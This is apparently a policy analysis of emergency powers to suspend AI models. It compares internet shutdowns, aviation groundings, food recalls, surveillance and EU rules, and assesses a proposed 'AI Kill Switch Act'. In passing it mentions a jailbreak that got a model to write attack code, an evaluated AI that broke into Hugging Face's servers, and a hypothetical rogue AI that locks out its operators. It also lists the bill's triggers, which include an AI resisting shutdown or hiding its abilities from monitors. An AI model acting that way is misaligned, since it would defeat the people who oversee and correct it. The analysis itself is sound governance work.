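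SERAP, one of the organisations that sued over Nigeria's Twitter ban, also went to court to obtain the agreement between the company and the government on Twitter's return. By July 2024 it had won a disclosure order but was still asking the president to comply, The Eagle Online's *Court to Lai Mohammed* reports. Similarly, the public knows only the outline of Anthropic's commitments to the US government. A duty to publish the reasons for an order would not reveal what a company promised to get the order lifted, unless the statute also covered those promises.

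### France and TikTok

The French case is the most useful for drafting an AI statute, because the judges accepted that the emergency was real and then explained how long a complete shutdown could last. Deadly riots began in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, on 13 May 2024, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. The prime minister decided to block TikTok there on 14 May, and technicians applied the block the next day. The government published no order. The petition from the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2024) challenges a decision "revealed" by the prime minister and the press.

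On 23 May a judge of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the block. French law requires people seeking urgent relief to show that a measure affects them immediately and concretely. The challengers had argued that a breach of free expression was serious enough for the judge to presume urgency. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the judge disagreed because other social networks and the press were still available and the government had promised to lift the block once order returned. La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* objects that the court relied on a promise that the block would soon end, and says that access took more than 24 hours to return after the state of emergency expired.

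An organisation defending AI users in general might fail for the same reason. A customer such as Legion, which had built its product on Fable, would have a much better chance of showing concrete harm.

The full ruling came on 1 April 2025, ten months after the block had ended. In *Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net* (2025), the Conseil d'État found that the prime minister had been entitled to act, because people were using TikTok to spread calls for violence and its recommendation system circulated them very quickly. But he could block the whole service only if no less restrictive technical measure was immediately available, and only for as long as it took to find one and put it in place. Switching off some of TikTok's features might have been enough. The judges annulled his decision as disproportionate because he had imposed a total block for as long as the unrest lasted,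 whether or not an alternative became available.

The judges rejected the argument that the block on TikTok had no legal basis. France's emergency law allows the interior minister to block online services that incite or glorify terrorism, and the government did not claim that TikTok had done so. The judges held that in exceptional circumstances the executive may go beyond its statutory powers if they are inadequate. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that this could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. Giving officials only a narrow power may therefore not restrain them, since the French government successfully claimed more power than the statute gave it.

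### Rulings that came after service had returned

The table adds two cases to those above. In June 2020, a Jakarta court ruled against shutdowns in Indonesia's Papua region in 2019, according to Access Now's *Internet shutdowns in Togo illegal*. In May 2025, the ECOWAS Court ruled against Senegal over shutdowns in June and July 2023, according to Internet Society's *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression* (2025).

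| Place | Time from shutdown to ruling on its lawfulness | Was service back by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 6 days | Partly |
| Kashmir | 5 months | Mostly not |
| Papua | About 9 months | Yes |
| New Caledonia | 10 and a half months | Yes |
| Nigeria | 13 months | Yes |
| Senegal | Nearly 2 years | Yes |
| Togo | 2 years and 9 months | Yes |

Five of the seven rulings came after users had their service back. These rulings could still affect later shutdowns, and the French one set a test that later governments could use. But Togo's conduct in 2025 shows that a late ruling can achieve little when a government is willing to ignore it. The seven cases are a tiny and unrepresentative share of the shutdowns in those years, since few people in Myanmar, for example, could hope to win a case against the military government.

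These courts at least decided the cases, whereas a US judge might well have dismissed the Nigerian or French case as moot. Congress could reduce that risk by letting customers claim a modest fixed sum for losses caused by an unlawful order. A claim for money can usually continue after the order ends, so a court could still decide whether the order was lawful.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

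Officials often choose a broad shutdown because they have no narrower tool ready. In the Kashmir case, the government's lawyer said it was not possible to block social media alone, and the judges replied that officials should have tried to find out. Similarly, the June order became a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not sort its users. The French test suits this situation well because it would have allowed the government to keep Fable offline while Anthropic built its new classifier, but only if Lutnick tied the order to that work. His order, which applied "until further notice", resembles the open-ended block that the French judges annulled.

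Many of the people a shutdown harms have nothing to do with the emergency. When the Congolese government cut off internet access in the city of Goma during fighting in January 2025, aid workers could not organise relief properly. Shutdowns in Russia have left parents of diabetic children unable to check glucose levels remotely. An order against a widely used AI model could harm bystanders in similar ways once hospitals and emergency services depend on it. However, a hospital can arrange a backup model more easily than a backup national telephone network.

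Governments are probably less tempted to use emergency orders on AI models for political ends than to use internet shutdowns that way, at least for now. A president who wants to disrupt a protest gains more by cutting off phones than by suspending a chatbot, because protesters can switch to another chatbot or do without one. It is more plausible that a government would abuse these orders to punish a company it dislikes. Nigeria acted against Twitter just after the company deleted the president's post, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were retaliation for its public criticism.

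The comparison between internet shutdowns and AI orders is weakest on what each is meant to stop. A network carries messages between people, and the danger comes from what they do, so blocking TikTok did not remove anyone's weapons. A model that writes working attack code may itself be the hazard, and suspending it removes the tool, at least until attackers find another. Doubts about whether shutdowns calm unrest are therefore no reason to think that AI orders fail. The free-expression arguments behind most of the shutdown rulings also apply less strongly to a model. They would hardly apply at all to an order halting tests of a research model that no customer uses, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

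The 313 shutdowns also can't be used to estimate how often the US government would misuse a power over AI, because authoritarian governments and armies at war imposed many of them. India and France are fairer comparisons, since both are democracies whose courts can overrule ministers. Even there, officials imposed shutdowns with no end date and published no order, and they corrected these failings only after someone sued.

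Monitoring groups can detect unannounced internet shutdowns by measuring traffic, which is how Access Now counts so many that governments never admitted. They would notice the complete withdrawal of a hosted model just as easily. A secret order to disable one capability would be harder to spot, since models often start refusing certain requests after an ordinary update. Researchers could send the same test prompts every day and record when the answers changed, but they would not know whether the company or the government had made the decision. Outsiders would often learn of these milder orders only if there were a duty to publish them.

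## Safety regimes in which officials act first and are reviewed within days

Most of the courts that ruled on internet shutdowns took months or years, partly because no law gave them a deadline. In the United States, laws on aviation, food safety and surveillance let an official act at once but require someone to review the decision within two, five or seven days. These regimes have operated for years, so there is some evidence on whether a quick review can also be thorough.

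### Grounding a pilot or an airline

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot, mechanic or airline needs to work. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately, under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020). The FAA must still tell the holder its reasons before acting, but it can act without a hearing.

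The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can go back to work while the appeal continues. Otherwise the holder stays grounded until a judge hears the full case, normally within 30 days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The NTSB has 60 days to decide the appeal, and a holder who loses can go to court.

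As written, this is close to the middle view. Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. But none of the first 24 people who asked for the review won, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*. Six had made procedural mistakes, such as forgetting to attach the order. In the other 18 cases, a rule required the judge to assume that the FAA's factual allegations were true.

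One of them was an airline dispatcher named Baird. An FAA audit had found gaps in her college's training records, and in March 2000 she sent the agency certified details of her training. She heard nothing for five months, until the FAA suspended her certificate by emergency order. The NTSB's chief judge, William Fowler, called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that nobody could prove she was qualified. In another case he ruled that an "emergency" can be serious without being urgent, and let the FAA ground a pilot over flights about 17 months earlier. He told AVweb's writer that it would be "hard to think of any" circumstances that could justify suspending an emergency order.

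Pilots' and airlines' groups later asked the NTSB to drop the assumption. According to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), the FAA's lawyers objected that judges cannot establish facts in five days and that the full hearing follows soon anyway. The business aviation group NBAA (2012) reported that the NTSB kept the assumption. However, the current rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets both sides submit evidence on whether the order needs to take effect at once.

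Under a rule like this, a judge reviewing the June order would have had to assume that Amazon's jailbreak was as dangerous as officials claimed, which Anthropic disputed. A law firm, MMO Legal Services, proposed a better rule to the NTSB. Officials would swear to their facts, the judge would presume those facts true unless the certificate holder rebutted them, and the holder would get a chance to fix the problem. Several groups also wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known about a problem before calling it an emergency. Congress could adopt both ideas for AI orders.

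The full hearing is much more demanding for the FAA. In August 2007 it revoked the certificates of Michael Tarascio, a charter company owner it accused of falsifying maintenance logs. An NTSB judge overturned the order in less than five weeks, according to AIN's *NTSB overturns FAA certificate revocation* (2007). The FAA grounded Air Trek, a Florida air ambulance company, in May 2008, and the NTSB did not rule against the FAA until the following April, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009). The NTSB later awarded the company its legal fees. Certificate holders can waive the 60-day deadline to gain time to prepare, which may explain the delay.

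Meeting a deadline also depends on having enough judges available. The NTSB's judges received 24 emergency appeals in under six weeks in spring 2025, while losing more than half their support staff. They stopped scheduling hearings in other cases to keep up, according to NTSB's *Standing Order 25-1*. On 1 October 2025 government funding lapsed and the NTSB sent all its judges home, so even emergency hearings stopped (NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025)). Funding returned six weeks later. Pilots stayed grounded in the meantime because an emergency order remains in force until a judge lifts it. If AI orders lapsed without review, such a delay would work against the government instead, but a budget dispute could then put a dangerous model back online.

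### Grounding a whole type of aircraft

The June order stopped a product that millions of people used, so the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 is a closer comparison than the suspension of one pilot. The FAA grounded the plane under a different power, which lets it issue emergency orders without notice if it immediately begins a proceeding about the emergency (U.S. Code).

The FAA grounded Boeing's 737-8 and 737-9 aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people within five months. It filed the full order for publication that afternoon. The order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), names the statutes it relies on, describes both crashes and explains how to challenge it in a federal appeals court. It finds that new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking pointed to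 a possible shared cause, which investigators needed to understand better. Officials can therefore publish a finding within hours even when they are unsure of it.

The FAA's order also made sensible exceptions. Aircraft already in the air could land, and owners could get permits to fly without passengers for storage, maintenance or tests. By contrast, Lutnick's order initially covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the jailbreak.

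But the grounding had no expiry date or automatic review, and it lasted 20 months, according to the FAA. A passengers' group sued for technical documents about Boeing's repairs, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington let the FAA keep them confidential. The FAA had published its finding but withheld much of the evidence, and the same approach would suit an AI order.

### Recalling food

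The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a food recall if there is a "reasonable probability" that the food is contaminated or contains an unlabeled allergen, and will cause serious illness or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop selling the food at once, but must offer a hearing within two days. The FDA's commissioner can order a recall only after that opportunity for a hearing. The FDA must then publish a press release naming the food and the risk, and report to Congress each year on its use of the power (U.S. Code).

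The process worked quickly in 2018, after six samples of powdered kratom, a plant product, from a Las Vegas company tested positive for salmonella. The FDA says it offered the company a voluntary recall on 30 March and ordered it to stop selling the products on 31 March. The company did not ask for a hearing in time, and the FDA announced the recall on 3 April. The FDA's published order to the company includes the legal test and the finding that the products met it (FDA).

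This was the first time the FDA had ordered a recall after a company refused to act, seven years after Congress gave it the power. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* lists no reportable action under the power in the 2024 fiscal year. Most companies probably agree to a recall because they know an order could follow. The two-day hearing is therefore mostly untested. It also offers less protection than a hearing before an independent judge, because the FDA conducts it.

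The FDA's power to detain suspect food has a stronger safeguard. The agency can detain food for up to 30 days while it decides whether to go to court. If the owner appeals, the agency must offer an informal hearing and decide the appeal within five days (Federal Register's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004)). If it misses that deadline, the statute ends the detention automatically. Congress could copy this rule almost word for word for AI orders, but have a court decide the appeal instead of the agency.

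### Surveillance that ends after seven days

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally must approve a wiretap on a suspected spy in advance. In an emergency, the attorney general can start one immediately, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days. If nobody applies in time or the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop and the government generally cannot use what it collected, which gives officials a reason to check their evidence before they begin.

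Of the regimes here, this one best answers the argument that secret threats and court deadlines are incompatible, because its judges read classified evidence every week and the target learns nothing. But Congress has had to extend the deadline twice, from 24 hours in the original 1978 statute to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. A very short limit for AI orders might come under similar pressure.

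The judge usually hears only from the government, so mistakes can go uncorrected. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications, none of which were emergency requests. It makes sense to keep a wiretap secret from its target, but an AI company already knows about the order against it, so its lawyers could attend at least part of the hearing and correct such mistakes.

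### Australia's last-resort powers

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers serious incidents, such as cyberattacks, that affect essential services. The home affairs minister can authorise the head of the department to issue directions to a company. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spy agency, can work on the company's computers itself, but only if the prime minister and defence minister agree. The Act covers data storage and processing, so the powers might apply to a cloud company that runs an AI model.

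The minister must meet strict conditions before directing a company to act. The incident must seriously threaten the country's stability, defence or security, and no other regulatory system can offer a practical and effective response. The company must also be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the direction must be proportionate and technically feasible. Proportionality and technical feasibility would have mattered in June, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

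Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue another for the same incident. The Act does not require the minister to publish it or to get a court's approval. Parliament also excluded these decisions from the main statute on judicial review, leaving companies with narrower and more difficult routes to court. Most of Australia's safeguards are therefore in the test the minister applies, with few for checking the decision, so a company has to trust the minister to apply the test honestly.

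### European product and platform rules

Article 18 of European Union Regulation 2019/1020 sets a general procedure for restricting dangerous products. The authority must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision. The company normally gets at least ten working days to reply beforehand. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The regulation does not define "promptly", and the authority reviews its own decision.

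The EU's AI Act applies this procedure to AI. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict the system, and other governments and the European Commission then have up to three months to object. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as Fable, to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation.

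All three articles have applied since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable returned, so there is little experience with them yet. During 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so national authorities have less to enforce under Article 79 for now. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

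Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, is the only one of these EU powers with a fixed time limit. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can require a platform to take measures for up to three months, and can extend this by up to three more. It can do so only if a board of national regulators recommends the decision first. The Commission must publish the decision and report to the board at least monthly. The platform chooses the measures, which makes an unnecessary shutdown less likely but would be a drawback if the platform denied that there was a problem.

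### Regulators that suspended chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator in the West to suspend a major chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. On 30 March, without a prior hearing, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy with immediate effect, and it published the order the next day. Its reasons were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages.

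OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, including a clear privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Publishing the reasons and conditions evidently did not stop the Garante from acting quickly, and OpenAI could see exactly what to fix. The order was also easier to obey than Lutnick's because it depended on users' location rather than their nationality, so OpenAI could comply by blocking one country.

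The courts were much slower. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Garante later removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the Garante had no jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the rules (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026).

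That ruling does not show that the emergency order was unlawful. EU rules generally put the regulator of a company's home country in charge. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in 2023, but by the time of the fine it had made an Irish company responsible for its European users. No court seems to have ruled on the emergency order, since OpenAI worked with the Garante to get it lifted.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. On 28 January 2025 it asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and published its reasons. The order had no end date. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian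 app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its main models and run them.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People had used Grok to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia the next day (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Malaysia's regulator explained that it had twice sent notices to X, the social network that hosts Grok, and that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

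Both governments were less open about why they lifted the blocks. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, citing "additional preventive and security measures" that it did not describe, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised in writing to comply with the law and said it had restricted some features, Republic World (2026) reported. Indonesian officials said they would keep checking and might reimpose the ban, according to Marketing-Interactive. Italy's 2023 demands of OpenAI were public, but outsiders know about as little of X's promises as they do of Anthropic's.

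The ChatGPT and Grok suspensions, like the June order, lasted about two to four weeks. All ended after talks between the company and the regulator, before any court had ruled. A review that begins after a month would have come too late for all of them. These cases are less informative about secret threats, because the regulators were dealing with privacy failures and images that the public already knew about.

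### What may not carry over to AI

Officials in older fields can usually rely on a settled standard. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018) lists hazards serious enough for a recall, such as salmonella in ready-to-eat food. A laboratory can test for salmonella, and a company that doubts the result can test again. The legal test of "reasonable probability" is vague, but it rests on clear science. Nobody has an equivalent test for a dangerous jailbreak. In June a judge would have had to decide within a few days, without an accepted threshold, whether what Fable had done was dangerous.

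Standards can develop, however. Testers can already compare models' abilities on AISI's simulated networks, and Congress could require officials to report results from tests like these. Until such tests are widely accepted, judges could focus a first review on questions they can answer now, such as whether the statute covers the order, whether competing models can do the same thing, and whether a filter would be enough.

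The older regimes also benefit from specialist reviewers. The NTSB's judges hear dozens of emergency cases a year and know what a maintenance log should look like. A court for AI orders might see one case a year, too few to build expertise or justify a permanent staff. The surveillance court could hear these cases, because its judges have security clearances and Congress has let them appoint outside technical experts since 2015. But the court's rules would have to change to let the company take part.

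Publishing a warning can also be riskier for AI models than for food. Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026) reported that a New York company refused in October 2026 to recall smoked fish made without controls against botulism, so the FDA published a warning. People who read the warning can avoid the fish, but a warning about a jailbreak would help attackers find it unless the provider had already taken the model offline. The 737 MAX order is therefore a better example for an AI statute to follow than a food warning.

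Most aviation orders affect one pilot or a small airline, and most recalls affect one company's products. A wrong order against a widely used AI model could cost thousands of businesses money before the first hearing. That is a reason to require a stricter review than the NTSB's five-day check, and to judge any AI bill, including the AI Kill Switch Act, by what the reviewer may examine as well as by its review timetable.

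| Regime | Trigger | Who orders | What officials publish | First review | In force meanwhile? | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot and airline certificates | Air-safety emergency | FAA | Nothing required at once; reasons go to the holder | NTSB judge, 5 days after a request | Yes | No fixed limit; final NTSB decision due in 60 days |
| US aircraft groundings | Air-safety emergency | FAA | Full order, for the 737 MAX | Court, if someone sues within 60 days | Yes | None |
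| US food recalls | Reasonable probability of serious harm | FDA | Press release naming the food and risk | FDA hearing, within 2 days | Yes | None |
| US food detention | Reason to believe that food is adulterated or misbranded | FDA | Nothing required | FDA decision, 5 days after an appeal | Yes, but lapses if the FDA misses the deadline | 30 days |
| US emergency surveillance | No time to get a court order first | Attorney general | Nothing | Application to a judge within 7 days | Yes | 7 days without a judge's approval |
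| Australia, Part 3A | Serious incident and no other effective response | Home affairs minister | Nothing required at once | No deadline | Yes | 20 days, renewable |
| EU urgent product measures | Urgent risk to health, safety or other protected interests | National authority | Exact grounds go to the company | Same authority, "promptly" | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Risky AI system that breaks the rules | National authority | Exact grounds go to the company | Same authority if urgent; objections within 3 months | Yes | None |
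| EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 94 | Breach of the rules or serious risk from a general-purpose model | European Commission | Exact grounds go to the developer | Commission, "promptly" if urgent | Yes | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Serious threat to public security or health | European Commission, on a board's recommendation | The decision | Monthly reports to the board | Yes | 3 months, plus up to 3 more |

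## The AI Kill Switch Act tested against the three safeguards

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), now before Congress, would give the secretary of homeland security emergency power to order a company to shut down a model at once, much as the FAA can ground an airline. But the order would have no end date, the secretary would not have to publish it, and no court would have to rule on it by a set date.

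### Which companies and models the bill covers

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, priced at US cloud rates. It covers companies that offer such a system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer their models only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use are exempt.

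"Such technology" could mean each model separately or all of a company's large models together. If the test applies to each model separately, the power could not cover a new model until the January after its release, and could never cover one that a company uses only internally. Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, for example, so Fable earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could settle by rule which meaning applies. The bill has the secretary, working through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

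The CyberScoop commentary argues that CISA would have too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an AI agent is. A small company's model could be more dangerous than a large company's, but officials can check spending and sales far more easily than danger. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power to rewrite the definition of those incidents.

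The bill deliberately omits open-weight models. Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change a downloaded model however they like, so the government cannot work with the developer to fix it.

### What the secretary could order

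Every covered company would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. An emergency order could require any of these actions.

*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes the Act's response as "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the Act's text is weaker than that. It lists slowing a model, disabling one capability and returning to an earlier version only as options that CISA must consider when it writes its rules, so companies might never have to build them. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the secretary does not have to choose the mildest measure that would work or weigh the harm to users. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the secretary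 does not have to consider that risk before signing an order. A court might read these duties into "proportionate", though American judges have little practice with proportionality tests.

A company that disobeys an order could owe up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its large models, so the maximum fine is more than 14 times that. Over 18 days, the length of the June order, the fines could reach $360 million. The company would get a hearing before it had to pay, and good faith could reduce the fine. Even so, few companies would risk fines this large to find out whether an order was lawful.

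The bill is oddly lenient about switches that don't work. A company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it would not have violated the law, even if the defect prevented a shutdown. Companies also would not have to test their switches before an emergency. The Washington Examiner op-ed against the bill describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The ability to shut a system down would be of little use in that situation unless someone had practised using it.

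### Whether the bill reaches the events its sponsors cite

The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
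- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In their announcement, published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors wrote that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face intrusion and by the hacking abilities that led to the June order on Fable and Mythos. The bill probably would not have covered the June case, and it is unclear whether it would have covered the July intrusion.

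Amazon's researchers found the June jailbreak by testing Fable's safeguards, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. Even if a user had found it outside a test, nobody had died, and Fable had done what its user asked. Officials could argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but that reading would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control. The announcement also mentions models with "insufficient guardrails", but the list of incidents does not include them. If foreign agents had used Fable to do $100 million of damage, the secretary might have been able to act, but only afterwards.

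The July intrusion began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so CyberScoop concludes that the bill excludes "the exact scenarios" that prompted it. One could reasonably argue that the bill still covers the intrusion, because it defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and the agents on Hugging Face's servers were no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was still running, so the exclusion might still apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, which would leave out the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. The bill's text is less clear on this point, which again depends on what "such technology" means.

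The timing helps explain the mismatch. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The sponsors therefore wrote the testing exclusion before the public knew of the incident, and they kept it when they introduced the bill on 23 July.

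Both gaps are easy to fix. Congress could end the exclusion as soon as a test affects computers outside it. It could also let the secretary act on "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", a phrase the sponsors already use in the part about CISA's rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to think the bill already does this, since he praises it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But officials can claim a credible risk much more easily than they can claim ten deaths, so a wider trigger would make the missing safeguards matter more.

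### The review timetable

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued an order to reconsider it, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. Under the rules for detained food, by contrast, the detention ends if the FDA misses its deadline.

The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. If it has asked the secretary to reconsider, it may have to wait for an answer first, because the D.C. Circuit generally treats a decision as unfinished while the same party's request is pending. An appeals court also normally works from a written record, whereas a trial judge could question the engineers who tested the model.

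The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. In Anthropic's challenge to one of the Pentagon's labels, which went straight to the same court, the judges refused a stay after 30 days. They agreed to expedite the case because Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Even so, they ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued.

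The government also suggested in that case that the statute left the judges no power to grant a stay. The judges refused a stay on other grounds and did not decide whether they had that power. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention court-ordered stays, so government lawyers might try the argument again unless Congress adds a sentence ruling it out.

The bill provides for much better court review than ECRA, the law Lutnick used, because it lacks ECRA's exemption from most of the APA. Judges could probably review whether the secretary had evidence for the finding and explained it coherently, which they probably could not have done for the June order.

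### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no expiry date for an order or for the power to make one. The secretary could leave an order in force for years without having to renew it.

The secretary would not have to publish the order or the finding behind it. Companies would have to tell users about an order and how it might affect them, so the public would usually know that one existed. Nothing forbids a company from publishing the text. Congress would get a report containing the finding, the actions ordered and the company's name, but the bill sets no deadline for that report and does not require a public version. It also does not require the secretary to explain why a milder measure would not have worked.

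Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws. The exemption makes sense for details of a jailbreak or of how a company guards its weights, but it would also cover nonpublic details in the incident reports that companies must file within 15 days. That could make it hard for outsiders to check whether the secretary had restricted one company and spared another after a similar incident. The exemption doesn't apply to the secretary's own finding, though officials could try to withhold that under other exemptions.

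The bill gives users no right to challenge an order, because both routes of appeal are open only to the company that received it. Customers like Legion might be worse off than they were in June. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders because Congress had set up a route of appeal for milk handlers and left consumers out. Government lawyers could argue the same about a law that mentions only AI companies. The lack of a user appeal matters most when the secretary orders a company to suspend a particular account. The secretary may pick out accounts that pose a risk of breaking the provider's terms of service, and the provider has little reason to spend money defending one customer.

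The bill also leaves the existing powers in place. Lieu criticises the June order as improvised with "a blunt trade instrument", but a commerce secretary could still send another export letter to avoid the new procedure.

### A disputed jailbreak, hour by hour

Two invented cases illustrate how much the missing safeguards matter. Each compares the June letter, the bill as written, and a third version that adds three rules. Under those rules, the department publishes the statute, the test and its finding within 24 hours. A court must rule by day 10, whether or not the company sues, and the order ends on day 14 unless the court extends it. The third version is an illustration, and its time limits are not in any pending bill.

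It resembles the proposal in Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, wants a new agency to check a claimed danger within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The agency would have 30 days to produce a written determination, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. He argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would only have to check one specific claim against test results it already held from before the model's release. But the government's existing testing center, on which he would build the agency, has only about 30 staff. His order would also come after the check, and attackers can do a lot of harm in three days, so the illustration lets the secretary act before the check.

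In the first case, a security firm tells officials that it got a newly released hosted model to write working attack code. The developer replies that rival models will do the same. Officials cannot tell by evening who is right, so they act. For the bill's two columns, suppose that the secretary calls the jailbreak a loss of control, and that the company asks for reconsideration at the last moment, is refused on day 7 and sues the same day. For the last two rows, suppose that the D.C. Circuit takes as long as it did in Anthropic's case.

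| Time since the order | June letter | Bill as written | Bill with three safeguards (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Company needs a licence to serve foreigners | Company must suspend the model | Company must suspend the model |
| Hour 5 | Model offline for everyone | Model offline, users notified | Model offline, users notified |
| Hour 24 | Nothing due | Nothing due | Department publishes its finding |
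| Hour 48 | Nothing due | Last chance to ask for reconsideration | Last chance to ask for reconsideration |
| Day 7 | Nothing due | Secretary refuses or stays silent | Secretary refuses or stays silent |
| Day 10 | Nothing due | Nothing due | Court rules, probably for the company |
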